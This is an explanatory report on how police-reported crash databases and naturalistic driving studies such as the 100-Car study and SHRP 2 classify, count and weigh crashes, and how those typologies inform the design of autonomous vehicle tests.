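# Naturalistic driving data and crash types in the design of autonomous vehicle tests

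## Two kinds of crash data and why tests start from them

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, without needing a human driver. Companies test these vehicles before running them with nobody at the wheel, and many of the tests copy situations in which human drivers often crash, such as a car standing in the lane ahead, a driver turning across oncoming traffic, or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Developers and regulators learn about such situations from two kinds of record. Police-reported crash data are databases that government staff compile from police crash reports. Naturalistic driving studies record ordinary people's everyday driving with cameras and sensors in their vehicles and no experimenter present. The two kinds of record contain very different information, and the claims a test can support depend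 a good deal on which kind it was based on.

SAE International, an engineers' association that sets voluntary standards, defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire moment-to-moment task of driving on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road and reacting to it, but not choosing the destination. Waymo (2020), the company that began as Google's self-driving car project, uses this definition in its account of its safety methods. SAE also defines the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which engineers designed the system to work, such as particular roads, weather and times of day. Test designers can use this domain to decide which crashes matter. For example, they can leave out motorway pile-ups in snow when testing a taxi service confined to the streets of one warm city.

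### Why developers do not simply drive and wait

The United States has millions of crashes a year, but they are rare per mile driven. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), Americans drove 3,294 billion miles in 2024 and had 6.18 million police-reported crashes, or about one every 530,000 miles. Of those crashes, 36,297 were fatal, or about one every 91 million miles. Deaths fell from 39,254 in 2024 to an early estimate of 36,640 in 2025, according to Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026).

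A test fleet that waits for such events collects them very slowly, especially if it drives well. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the US research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death just to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Testing on public roads has other problems besides mileage. A crash can hurt someone, and it happens at only one speed and distance, with no way to rerun it after changing the software. On a test track or in a simulator, engineers can drive the vehicle toward a stopped car as often as they like, at 20 mph and then at 40, and repeat the whole set after each new software version. Waymo still uses public roads alongside simulation and closed-course tests, and uses the results of each to inform the others.

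Starting from known crash situations still carries some risk, because it assumes that what goes wrong for human drivers is a useful guide to what will go wrong for an autonomous vehicle. The assumption is sound for other road users, who are still people and will still brake suddenly and pull out of driveways. It is less certain for the vehicle itself. A system that is never distracted by a phone may handle a stopped car easily but have trouble with something that no human driver would notice.

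### One rear-end crash, recorded twice

A car has been stopped for some seconds in a queue at a red light. The driver behind is reading a message, looks up late, brakes, and runs into it. The impact crushes a bumper but hurts nobody, and the police write a report. Researchers would classify this crash under the pre-crash scenario "lead vehicle stopped". A pre-crash scenario is the vehicles' movements and the critical event immediately before a crash.

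In the United States, the report may end up in one of NHTSA's databases. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) covers every fatal crash. The Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS), which replaced the General Estimates System (GES) in 2016, covers a sample of all police-reported crashes, from minor damage to deaths. According to NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026), staff sample about 50,000 reports a year from 60 sites chosen to reflect the country, and trained coders turn each report into about 120 data elements without collecting any further information.

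Now suppose that the driver behind had also volunteered for a naturalistic study. The largest, run under the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), followed some 3,400 US drivers over about 34 million miles. As Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, describe the equipment, four cameras covered the driver's face, the driver's hands, and the road ahead and behind, while other instruments logged speed, pedal use, acceleration and radar returns. Analysts then watched the video and coded each event according to the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Researcher Dictionary for Safety Critical Event Video Reduction Data* (2015). The same crash looks like this in the two sources:

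| | Police-reported data (CRSS) | Naturalistic study (SHRP 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Following car beforehand | "Going straight" | Going straight at constant speed, with the measured speed throughout |
| What made the crash imminent | "Other vehicle stopped", in the same lane | Vehicle ahead stopped for more than two seconds, timed from its first appearance on the forward camera |
| Driver's response | "Braking", if the report mentions it | The millisecond of the first visible reaction, then the braking itself |
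| Telephone | A distraction code, if the officer learned of it | Start and end of its use, from five seconds before the conflict began |
| Car in front | Its own full set of codes | Only what the other car's cameras and radar caught |
| Type | Rear end, lead vehicle stopped | Conflict with lead vehicle; rear-end, striking |
| Harm | An injury grade for each person | A crash severity level, judged from video, sensors and any known injury |

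The police codes are enough to classify and count the crash, but not to re-create it. For that, a test engineer needs to know how the speed and the gap changed over the last five seconds and when the brakes came on, and nobody can work out either from the codes. *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* justifies the naturalistic method because crash databases and police reports cannot give accurate information about the seconds before a crash.

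The video is also incomplete. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute warns analysts that they see events from only one vehicle and often learn very little about the other driver. If the volunteer had been in the front car, the study would have recorded the jolt but probably nothing about the message.

### What counts as a crash

The two sources define "crash" differently. CRSS includes a crash only if police completed a report, at least one motor vehicle was travelling on a public road, and there was damage, injury or death. Hankey and colleagues use a much broader definition. They count any contact with an object, at any speed, that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy, as well as any unplanned departure from the road, even if only one tyre leaves it. They grade severity on four levels. Level 1 includes airbag deployments, rollovers, towed vehicles and injuries that warrant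 a doctor. Level 2 starts at roughly $1,500 of damage and would probably include the crushed bumper. Level 3 is contact with little or no damage, and level 4 is a low-risk tyre strike, such as clipping a kerb on a tight turn.

If the driver had looked up half a second sooner and stopped a foot short, the event would not appear in the police data, but SHRP 2 would include it as a near-crash, an event in which only a rapid evasive manoeuvre, by the volunteer or by someone else, prevented a crash. Hankey and colleagues require that there was no contact, that no one left the road, that the volunteer had not planned the manoeuvre, and that it had to be quick, though how quick is a matter of judgement. NSTSCE, a transport-safety research centre at Virginia Tech, notes that near-crashes are far more common than crashes but hard to define and to grade, because there is no impact to measure.

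These definitions produce very different crash rates. In *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) compared ten years of US crash data with the SHRP 2 recordings. They found about 47 crashes per million miles in SHRP 2, against roughly three vehicles per million miles in non-fatal police-reported crashes. The comparison is rough because one figure counts crashes and the other counts vehicles, but adjusting for that would not close a gap of more than tenfold. Many small crashes are never reported to the police. The National Safety Council (NSC) estimates that the United States had 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, more than twice the police-reported total. NHTSA accepts that many crashes go unreported but says that most of them involve minor damage and no significant injury. That is a fair defence for a regulator interested in harm, but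 it is less help to someone who wants to know how often vehicles hit things.

For serious crashes, the advantage reverses. *SynSHRP2* (2025), a synthetic dataset derived from the SHRP 2 recordings, has 1,340 crashes, of which 76 are at the most severe level and 134 at the next. The other 1,130 are minor crashes and tyre strikes. A study this size is too small to provide useful data on fatal crashes. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, 34 million miles of driving would produce about 0.4 deaths on average.

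### Which source the well-known figures come from

Accounts of autonomous-vehicle testing often report that a few types of crash make up most of the total, for example that four types account for 84% of crashes. Such figures come from police reports, though they are easily misattributed to naturalistic driving data because developers use both sources side by side. Let's Talk Autonomous Driving's *Testing Crash Avoidance*, a public page about Waymo's methods, cites NHTSA for the 84% figure and describes Waymo's tests as starting from 37 pre-crash scenarios based on almost 6 million police-reported crashes. The classification behind such lists appeared in *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research* (2007), which used GES records for 2004.

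SHRP 2 could hardly have produced these figures, because its 210 more serious crashes would average fewer than six per scenario across 37 scenarios, and all of them came from volunteers at six sites.

Naturalistic studies supply the motion that police codes lack, the driver's behaviour in the last seconds before a crash, near-crashes, and small crashes that no one reported. They also record driving in which nothing happens, which matters as much as the rest. Hankey and colleagues explain why with the example of mirror checks. Drivers check their mirrors so often that many crashes will follow shortly after a check, and someone who studied only crashes might conclude that mirrors are dangerous. Analysts therefore compare crashes with baselines, which are randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving coded in the same way. If drivers check a mirror in, say, 30% of both crashes and baselines,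 the crashes give no reason to blame mirror checks. If they hold a phone in 30% of crashes but only 5% of baselines, the difference needs an explanation.

Baselines also measure exposure, which means how often drivers meet a situation or how many miles they drive in a given setting. Ali and colleagues report that turns at junctions appear in 2.3% of SHRP 2 baselines but involve 27.3% of the vehicles in non-fatal police-reported crashes, far more than their share of driving would suggest. Among vehicles in fatal crashes, the share drops to 13.3%. The sources define a turn somewhat differently, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but the pattern is clear enough that a designer who ranks situations by number of crashes will get a different list from one who ranks them by number of deaths.

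### From a crash record to a claim about safety

Six steps lead from records like these to a statement about how safe a vehicle is: record, classify, parameterise, select, judge and infer. All six can be applied to the rear-end crash.

Police and in-car instruments record crashes. Coders then classify each crash by scenario, such as "lead vehicle stopped", and place that scenario in a crash type group, a broad family such as rear-end crashes. Engineers parameterise the scenario by replacing the words with quantities (approach speed, the distance at which the stopped car comes into view, the grip of the road) and giving each a range. Ali and colleagues propose taking the crashes from police data and filling in missing speeds and accelerations from naturalistic driving data, provided that both sources describe the same operational design domain. This is sensible, but people who drive through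 a junction without incident may not drive like the people who crash there, so using their speeds could make the test too gentle.

Nobody can run every combination of values, so engineers select some. One test might have the vehicle approach a stopped car at 30 mph on a dry road, with the car in view from 40 metres. An alert driver could stop in that distance, so a collision looks like a clear failure. If the stopped car comes into view only 8 metres away, a vehicle at the same speed will hit it even if it brakes at once, and the pass mark has to allow for that.

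The last step is to infer from the tests how the vehicle will perform on the road, which requires information the tests do not supply. A vehicle that stops in time in every run has shown that it can handle those runs. To estimate its crashes per mile, an analyst must also know how often it will come upon a stopped car on the streets where it operates, how closely the track or simulator matches those streets, and what else it will encounter there.

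## How crashes are sorted into types and how few types cover most of them

A car that runs into stopped traffic and a car that slides off an icy bend call for different tests, so analysts have to sort crash records into types before engineers can use them. How concentrated crashes appear to be depends largely on how analysts define the types. In the same year of US police data, the four most common types make up 40% of crashes under one set of definitions and 85% under another.

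### From General Motors' 44 crashes to 37 scenarios

The current US lists go back to work at General Motors in the 1990s. Engineers there wanted a simple description of American crashes to decide which safety devices to develop first. Using the 1991 GES records and samples of police reports from Michigan and North Carolina, they divided the crash problem into 100 scenarios, each about 1% of the whole. They then merged similar ones, which left 44.

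*Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research* reproduces the list. Each entry describes how a crash happens, and often why. In "wave to go", a driver leaves a gap and waves another driver through it, into the path of a third. In "stutter stop", a driver starts to move off at a junction, then changes their mind and stops, and the driver behind, who was watching the cross traffic, hits the car from behind. In "pedal miss", the driver's foot misses the brake.

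A shared list of crash types also let engineers avoid counting the same benefit twice. Two safety devices that each prevent 10% of crashes will together prevent about 20% if they act on entirely different crashes, but only about 10% if they act on the same ones. The list prevents double counting only if each crash belongs to one category.

The stories were hard to count, though, because police codes have no entry for a missed pedal, and repeating the exercise with newer data would have taken a lot of work. The US Department of Transportation built its own list from codes already in its databases. It had 65 scenarios under ten crash types, such as a vehicle turning left into a pedestrian crossing the road. The list left out crashes with more than two vehicles and some rare kinds, such as vehicle failures.

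In 2007, analysts at the department's Volpe Center merged the two lists and applied the result to the 2004 GES records. They ended up with 37 scenarios, including "other". They sorted every police-reported crash that involved at least one light vehicle (a car, van, sport utility vehicle or light pickup) into these scenarios. That came to about 5,942,000 crashes, or 96% of the national total. Eleven of the scenarios, including both cyclist scenarios, match nothing in General Motors' list. These eleven account for about 10% of the crashes.

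*Description of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios* (Najm, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2013) updated the statistics with records from 2004 to 2008 and identified 17 scenarios that cars might avoid by exchanging radio messages. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) defined a new set of 36 scenarios in nine crash type groups: control loss, road departure, animal, pedestrian, cyclist, lane change, opposite direction, rear-end and crossing paths. In an average year, these groups accounted for about 5,020,000 police-reported crashes (89% of the total) and 24,534 fatal crashes (94%).

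The figure for fatal crashes filled a gap, because the 2007 analysts had to estimate deaths from the GES sample. FARS, the database of fatal crashes, lacked the codes they needed to identify scenarios. Lara, Skvarce and colleagues, engineers at the car-parts supplier Continental, note in *Harmonized Pre-Crash Scenarios for Reaching Global Vision Zero* that FARS gained its accident-type code only after 2010.

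### How a police record becomes a scenario

Sorting crashes into types relies mainly on three GES codes. "Accident type" describes the situation between the vehicles. "Movement prior to critical event" records what a vehicle was doing before its driver noticed the danger, and "critical event" records what made the crash imminent.

The analysts compared each record with 46 definitions in a fixed order. A crash goes to the first definition that fits it and drops out of all the others, so nobody can count it twice. At the end, the analysts pooled ten of the 46, such as rollovers on the road and cars with no driver, into "other", which left 37 scenarios. Take the earlier example of a driver who was reading a message and ran into a car waiting at a red light. The record of that crash goes through the list like this:

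1. Both cars had drivers, and nothing on either car failed, so the first two definitions do not fit.
2. Neither driver lost control, which rules out the two control-loss scenarios.
3. There was a red light, but the police did not charge anyone with running it and the cars' paths did not cross. "Running red light" does not fit, and there was no stop sign.
4. Nobody left the road, hit an animal, a pedestrian or a cyclist, or reversed.
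5. Neither car was turning, parking, changing lanes or drifting, and neither was oncoming.
6. That leaves the rear-end scenarios. The following car was going straight, so it was not making a manoeuvre. The car in front was not accelerating, moving slowly or slowing down.
7. The next definition, number 27, is "lead vehicle stopped", and it fits.

A record meets this last definition if its accident type is 21, 22 or 23. A record with any accident type from 20 to 43 also qualifies if the struck vehicle's prior movement is coded 5 (stopped in a traffic lane) or 7 (parked in a traffic lane), or if the striking vehicle's critical event is coded 50 (the vehicle ahead had stopped). A record can therefore qualify even if one of its codes is vague.

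The order of the definitions affects how a crash is classified. If the road had been icy and the driver had looked up in time but skidded into the same bumper, the damage would look identical. But the control-loss definitions come first, so the crash would leave the pool at step 2 and never reach the rear-end scenarios. The analysts chose this order with safety devices in mind, because a device that detects excessive speed or an approaching skid is useful whether the car would otherwise have hit another car or a tree. Someone designing a test of how well a vehicle notices stopped traffic might have preferred the opposite order.

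The boundaries between some types are also unclear. In about half of the two-vehicle "lead vehicle stopped" crashes, the car in front had slowed to a stop before the following driver hit it, so these crashes overlap with the separate "lead vehicle decelerating" scenario.

The analysts checked their scheme by reading 236 police reports from Massachusetts and classifying each one by hand. "Lead vehicle stopped" was the most common scenario, at 17%, close to the national 16%. However, 12 of the reports (5%) fell under "other", compared with 0.6% nationally. Seven of these were hit-and-runs, and one involved a towed car that sideswiped six parked cars. The gap may not be meaningful, because the sample is small and comes from one state in a snowy half-year. Hit-and-runs may also contribute to the gap, because the national coding puts them under another scenario whenever an earlier definition fits.

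### Five scenarios, 45% of crashes

"Lead vehicle stopped" is by far the largest scenario, with 975,000 crashes in 2004. The next four in the ranking are losing control while going straight or following a bend (529,000), turning at a junction without signals (435,000), "lead vehicle decelerating" (428,000) and drifting off the edge of the road (334,000). Changing lanes should have been fifth, since the same table lists 338,000 crashes for it, but the top five make up 45% of the total either way.

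If crashes were spread evenly over 37 scenarios, any five would hold about 14% of them. So crashes do cluster in a few scenarios, but how much they cluster depends partly on how the analysts defined those scenarios. Merging the stopped and decelerating scenarios, which overlap, would have raised the largest scenario's share from 16% of crashes to 24%. Splitting off the two-vehicle crashes in which the front car had just braked to a halt would instead have lowered that 16% to about 10%.

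In their first list, General Motors engineers divided the crash problem into 100 pieces of about 1% each, so any four cover only about 4%. Japan's crash database has 255 codes for typical accidents, which cover about 80% of the country's fatal crashes, according to Lara and colleagues. By contrast, just three broad types (rear-end, lane change and off-roadway) made up about 60% of US police-reported crashes in 2003, as Najm and Smith found in *Development of Crash Imminent Test Scenarios for Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS)*.

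High totals for whole lists are even less informative. The 36 named scenarios of 2007 cover 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes because the analysts set out to cover nearly every crash, and included scenarios as loose as "non-collision incident". The lower figure for the nine groups of 2019, 89%, does not show that crashes had become more varied. It may be lower partly because none of the nine has a name that suggests reversing or hitting an object in the road, which were separate crash types in 2007.

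### Where "four scenarios, 84% of crashes" comes from

Let's Talk Autonomous Driving's page about Waymo's testing attributes the 84% figure to data NHTSA published in 2015 and links to the document without giving its title. The page breaks the figure into four parts: 29% of vehicles were in rear-end crashes, 24% were turning or crossing at intersections, 19% ran off the edge of the road, and 12% were in crashes that involved changing lanes.

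In the NHTSA typologies, these four groups are crash types, which are broader than pre-crash scenarios. *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research* has a table that assigns each of its 37 scenarios to a crash type, and these four types contain 24 of them. The four most common scenarios cover only 40% of crashes.

There is also a mismatch between the heading, which refers to crashes, and the breakdown, which refers mostly to vehicles. The two can differ a good deal. If 30 crashes out of 100 involve one car and the other 70 involve two, the single-car crashes are 30% of crashes but only 18% of the vehicles. The 2004 data make it possible to work out the shares both ways:

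| Crash type group | Figure on the Waymo page | Share of crashes, 2004 | Share of vehicles, 2004 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 29% | 29% | 35% |
| Crossing paths | 24% | 24% | 28% |
| Run-off-road | 19% | 20% | 13% |
| Lane change | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Total | 84% | 85% | 89% |

The vehicle estimates assume that every crash with more than two vehicles involved the average number, 3.2. The page's figures are almost identical to the shares of crashes and quite unlike the shares of vehicles, especially for cars that ran off the road. The heading is therefore probably right, and the breakdown probably uses the word "vehicles" loosely. The match does not prove this, because a document from 2015 likely used data from later years.

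For a test designer, how broad the groups are matters more than how they are worded. "Crossing paths" includes a driver who runs a red light at speed, a driver who misjudges a gap while turning left across oncoming traffic, and a driver who creeps out from a side road behind a parked van. A company could run one test for each of the four groups and still have tested very few of the situations that make up the 84%.

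### Ranking by harm

The order changes once analysts weigh crashes by the harm they do. The 2007 typology uses a measure called functional years lost, which adds the years of life that people lose when they die to the years of normal functioning that survivors lose through injury. A death counts as 42.7 years and a minor injury as 0.07. The table shows eight of the 37 scenarios:

| Scenario | Crashes, 2004 | Share of crashes | Share of functional years lost |
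|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 975,000 | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Control loss, no prior action | 529,000 | 8.9% | 17.3% |
| Turning at a junction without signals | 435,000 | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| Lead vehicle decelerating | 428,000 | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Road edge departure, no manoeuvre | 334,000 | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Animal, no manoeuvre | 305,000 | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| Opposite direction, no manoeuvre | 124,000 | 2.1% | 7.4% |
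| Pedestrian, no manoeuvre | 39,000 | 0.7% | 5.2% |

An average "lead vehicle stopped" crash results in the loss of about three months of functional life, compared with about 3.7 years for an average crash in which a car going straight hits a pedestrian. That pedestrian scenario ranks 27th by number of crashes but sixth by years lost, while collisions with animals rank seventh by number and 24th by years lost. Choosing tests by frequency alone would therefore put animal collisions well ahead of this pedestrian scenario. All the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios together make up 1.7% of crashes but 8% of the years lost.

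The four groups behind the 84% figure still account for 80% of the years lost, but their order changes. Run-off-road crashes come first with 33%, followed by crossing-path crashes with 26%, while rear-end crashes drop from first to third with 16%.

These harm figures are rougher than the crash counts. Police officers grade injuries at the roadside without medical training, and the analysts converted those grades to a medical scale using factors from 1982–1986 data. The death figures come from the GES sample. Adjusting any of these could change the order of crash types with similar harm, but is very unlikely to eliminate the fifteenfold difference between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a stopped car.

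More recent data show the same shift in a setting much closer to that of a robotaxi. *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, by Kusano, Scanlon and their Waymo colleagues, uses CRSS and FARS records for 2016 to 2020, limited to urban crashes that involved a passenger vehicle, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, without snow, ice or heavy fog. These make up 41% of the country's less severe crashes but only 22% of its fatal ones. Among them, collisions between vehicles account for 74% of the less severe crashes, while collisions with pedestrians, fixed objects or motorcycles account for between 50% and 65% of the serious and fatal ones.

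A few patterns also account for many of the fatal crashes in this urban setting. In 68% of the fatal collisions between a passenger vehicle and a pedestrian, the vehicle was going straight and the pedestrian was crossing. In 42% of those between a passenger vehicle and a motorcycle, the vehicle was turning left across the path of an oncoming rider. A designer could build tests much more easily from patterns this specific than from a group as broad as "crossing paths".

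The European ASSESS project, which developed tests for systems that sense an imminent crash, also began by defining the accident scenarios most relevant to casualties, as Fagerlind, Heinig and colleagues describe in *Analysis of accident data for test scenario definition in the ASSESS project*.

### Other countries' lists

The International Organization for Standardization's technical report *Road vehicles — Pre-crash classification systems* (2025) describes ten systems, including ones from Sweden, Japan, France, Germany, China and the United States. They vary greatly in size. One French system has 168 pictograms for whole crashes, and a companion system has 49 for the situations of individual road users. Volvo Cars developed the Swedish system from 2005, starting with the accident-type codes in the US databases and later adding situations that police data often miss.

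Differences like these make it hard to tell whether countries have different crashes or only different codes. Lara and colleagues tried to find out by translating four national databases into one catalogue of 22 scenarios. The US database alone had 226 codes (92 for motor vehicles, 56 for pedestrians and 78 for cyclists). The share of crash participants whose codes could be translated automatically ranged from 70% in the United States to 82% in Japan. The remaining participants had codes that were too vague.

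In crashes between cars and motorcycles, the catalogue's crossing scenarios, seen from the car, made up 42% of the Chinese cases but 25% of the American ones. Crashes in which the car turned across the motorcycle's path made up 9% in China and 29% in the United States. Some of this difference may come from the data rather than from roads or riders, because the US database contains only fatal crashes and leaves out those that could not be classified. Still, differences this large are a good reason not to assume that a test set based on American crashes will suit Chinese streets.

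The classifications in the ISO report describe conflicts that lead to real crashes. ISO states that the report does not cover test scenarios for the conditions in which assisted or automated driving systems operate.

### Why a crash type is not a cause

The 2007 merger put crashes with different causes under one type. Four of General Motors' stories went into the single scenario "lead vehicle stopped". In one the driver was reaching for something on the floor, in another the driver's foot missed the brake pedal, in a third the driver failed to notice the stopped car, and in the fourth the driver was going too fast. A warning sound might help the driver who was reaching for the floor, but it would not help the one whose foot missed the brake. The merger also spread one cause over two types, since General Motors' "inattentive, rear" appears under both "lead vehicle stopped" and "lead vehicle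 decelerating".

Most classifications leave causes out on purpose. Volvo Cars' system, as ISO describes it, records only how the road users were moving in relation to each other. It has no codes for speed, grip or traffic signals, which analysts keep in separate variables. The 2007 typology is less strict, since it includes types such as losing control and running a red light, which partly describe why a crash happened. Grouping crashes by what triggered them takes much more detailed evidence. Researchers for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) used photographs and narratives from detailed on-scene investigations to study whether it could be done.

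Kusano and colleagues propose a classification that keeps type and cause apart but records both. It covers conflicts, a term that includes near-crashes as well as crashes, and it has five layers:

1. Conflict partners are the two parties, for example two light vehicles, or a light vehicle and a pedestrian. There are always exactly two, though one may be an object or the ground.
2. The conflict group is the broad layout, such as "front-to-rear" or "crossing road".
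3. The conflict perspective is the more detailed view from one party's position, such as that of a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. There are more than 100 of these.
4. The conflict role is either initiator or responder.
5. Contributing factors are the circumstances without which the conflict would not have happened, such as limited visibility, small margins or inattention.

The initiator is the road user whose surprising action starts the conflict, and the responder is the one who must react to avoid it. An action is surprising if it departs from what an accurate statistical model of traffic would predict in that place, whether or not anyone involved felt surprised. Failing to act can also count, as when a driver in a turning lane carries straight on.

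These roles are separate from legal fault. Suppose a driver brakes hard for a child who has run into the road, and a tailgating driver hits the car from behind. The law would usually blame the tailgater, but the driver who braked is the initiator, because the tailgater had to respond to the sudden braking. One road user can also hold both roles in turn. If car A pulls out and forces car B to brake, and car C then has to brake behind B, B is the responder to A and the initiator for C.

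The Waymo researchers identify contributing factors with a test from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. A short circuit cannot burn down a house by itself, and houses burn down for other reasons, but one can still be a necessary part of what caused a particular fire. Similarly, most people who read a message at the wheel reach the next junction unharmed, and many rear-end crashes involve no phone, but reading a message was a necessary part of what caused the crash at the red light. To keep the list of factors finite, the researchers include only those that someone could observe from outside, such as the direction of a driver's gaze.

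Police data can fill in the first three layers fairly well but the last two only in places. They can do so for pedestrian crashes because coders have recorded since 2016 whether the motorist or the pedestrian failed to yield. Among collisions with pedestrians who were crossing the road, the motorist failed to yield, and so counts as the initiator, in 26% of the less severe cases, 14% of the serious ones and 10% of the fatal ones. Drivers may really initiate fatal collisions less often, but part of the trend could also arise because pedestrians who died cannot tell the police what happened.

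The factors seen in video differ from those in police reports. Kusano and colleagues examined 57 pedestrian-initiated near-crashes from SHRP 2. In about 24% of them, one vehicle had slowed or stopped, which prompted the pedestrian to cross but also hid them from a second vehicle travelling in the same direction. Only about 1% of the police-reported cases have this label. The researchers do not determine whether such events seldom end in a crash or police reports omit them.

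The distinction between crash type and cause matters more for an automated vehicle than for a human driver. An automated system may brake late because it failed to recognise an object, and the resulting crash would be of the same type as one caused by a distracted driver. But data on how often people look at their phones would not help to predict how often the system makes that mistake.

Waymo's collision avoidance tests group scenarios by the typology and cover conflicts in which the Waymo vehicle is the responder. They would seem to leave out the crash at the red light. A car that has been waiting there for some seconds has done nothing surprising, so under the researchers' definitions, a Waymo vehicle that failed to slow down behind it would be the initiator.

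## What naturalistic driving studies record and what they found

The two best-known naturalistic driving studies, the 100-Car study and SHRP 2, are both American. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the 100-Car study in the early 2000s and later identified and coded the crashes in SHRP 2, which covered about 17 times as many miles.

### One hundred cars around Washington

For *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study*, Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) recruited commuters in northern Virginia and Washington, DC, through flyers and classified advertisements. They fitted instruments to 78 volunteers' own cars and paid each owner $125 a month, plus a bonus at the end. They lent the other 22 cars, which were leased, to drivers under 30 who did not own a suitable model. Only six models, generally dating from 1995 to 2003, were suitable, because the equipment needed custom-made brackets.

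Each car had five camera views, accelerometers, satellite positioning, and radar hidden from other drivers behind plastic number plates. Drivers could press a button above the mirror to flag anything unusual. They received no special instructions and seemed to be especially careful only in the first hour. People in leased cars had more conflicts than people of similar age in their own cars, though that difference could be due to chance.

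The researchers recorded each car for 12 to 13 months, collecting about 2 million miles and almost 43,000 hours of driving by 241 people. Of these, 109 were the main drivers and the rest were relatives and friends who borrowed the cars. The cameras and sensors recorded 82 crashes, of which only 15 were reported to the police. Thirteen crashes had incomplete data, in some cases because the car's computer was still starting up. That left 69 crashes to analyse, along with 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder conflicts.

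The researchers wanted to record many crashes, so they recruited extra drivers under 25 and people who drove a lot. Even so, most drivers had no crash. About eight drivers had three or four each, or roughly 28 in total, so the habits of a few people strongly affect any statistics based on the 69 crashes.

### SHRP 2

SHRP 2 recorded its volunteers from 2010 to 2013. According to Hankey and colleagues, Seattle, Tampa and Buffalo each supplied more than 20% of the data. Durham, North Carolina, supplied about 15%, and the college towns of State College, Pennsylvania, and Bloomington, Indiana, supplied most of the rest. FHWA's early *SHRP2 Safety Fact Sheet* gives the volunteers' ages as 16 to 80 and the total distance as 49.5 million miles. Later sources put the distance much lower. Ali and colleagues count 34.5 million miles and more than 3,500 participants.

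Recording usually began about 30 seconds after the driver turned the ignition on and ended when they turned it off. The equipment recorded whoever was driving, which often included people who had never agreed to take part. Staff checked who was driving in almost 6.5 million trip files. They excluded 15% of the files, mostly because the driver had probably not consented, and kept about 5.5 million.

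According to the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, a companion database covers 12,538 miles of road in and around the six sites, including curves, slopes, lighting, signs and junctions. By matching trips to a road map, analysts can search the recordings for a particular kind of driving, such as left turns at junctions, and measure how often it happens and how fast people drive when doing it. Test designers need this kind of information to set the speeds and distances for a left-turn test.

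### Finding a crash in a million hours of video

SHRP 2 has more than a million hours of video, too much to watch, so the Virginia Tech analysts ran about a dozen algorithms, called triggers, that searched the sensor data for movements typical of a crash or a sudden attempt to avoid one. Reviewers then watched the video around each possible event and decided what had happened.

The table lists eight of the triggers. Accelerations are in g, the acceleration due to gravity. Braking at 0.65 g slows a car by about 14 mph every second. A trigger counts as valid if the video showed a crash, a near-crash or a milder conflict.

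| Trigger | Threshold | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | At least 0.65 g | 22% |
| Braking on a freeway | At least 0.3 g | 8% |
| Anti-lock brakes | The system activates | 4% |
| Sudden change of direction | From turning at 8 degrees per second one way to 8 the other way within 0.75 seconds, at 30 mph or more | 3% |
| Sideways acceleration | At least 0.75 g for 0.2 seconds | 2% |
| Forward acceleration | At least 0.5 g | 2% |
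| Evasive steering | Sideways acceleration changes by more than 1 g per second for 0.8 seconds | 1% |
| Swerve | A full left-right swing in the rate of turn within 2 seconds, above a set strength | Under 1% |

Even the best trigger was usually wrong. Hard braking produced 9,256 valid triggers out of an implied total of about 42,000. Slightly more than half of the valid ones marked only milder conflicts, so about one hard-braking trigger in nine led reviewers to a crash or near-crash. Volunteers who pressed the in-car button did nearly as well as the best algorithm, at 15%, although some were describing conflicts between other people.

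Reviewing false alarms takes fairly little time. In the 100-Car study, a trained reviewer could judge about 50 candidate events an hour. Dingus and colleagues tried to replace reviewers with a purely numerical definition of a near-crash, but this failed because the movements in a near-crash were almost identical to those in many ordinary driving situations. Radar also lost the critical vehicle at times. In one crash, a driver swerved around the car ahead, grazed it and hit a telephone pole. The other car had left the radar's field of view by the time the driver hit the pole.

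Missed events are harder to deal with. The SHRP 2 reviewers started with the most violent movements and watched parts of about 6.7% of the trip files. Hankey and colleagues therefore expected the undetected crashes to be mostly minor, but they were less confident about near-crashes, which can be very dangerous without violent movement. If another car narrowly misses the side of a volunteer's car and the volunteer does not react, the sensors may register nothing unusual.

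The database has since grown. The 2016 report had 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, while Ali and colleagues (2024) count about 2,000 and 7,000. If reviewers kept to the same definitions, they missed at least a fifth of the crashes and three-fifths of the near-crashes in the first search.

The triggers may also affect which kinds of near-crash the database includes. In the 2016 figures, the two braking triggers and the anti-lock trigger account for 96% of the triggers that led to near-crashes, but only 52% of those that led to crashes. Braking may be how most drivers avoid a crash, but the search was also better at finding hard braking than anything else, so near-crashes that drivers escaped by steering, or by luck, are probably under-represented.

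### How reviewers code an event

Once reviewers had confirmed a crash or near-crash, they coded 75 variables for it, from the driver's manoeuvres and behaviour to the weather. They coded 37 of the same variables for each baseline. The sample has about 32,000 baselines, of which 20,000 are balanced, meaning that each driver's share of them matches that driver's share of the total driving time above 5 mph. The 5 mph threshold excludes long waits at red lights from the comparison.

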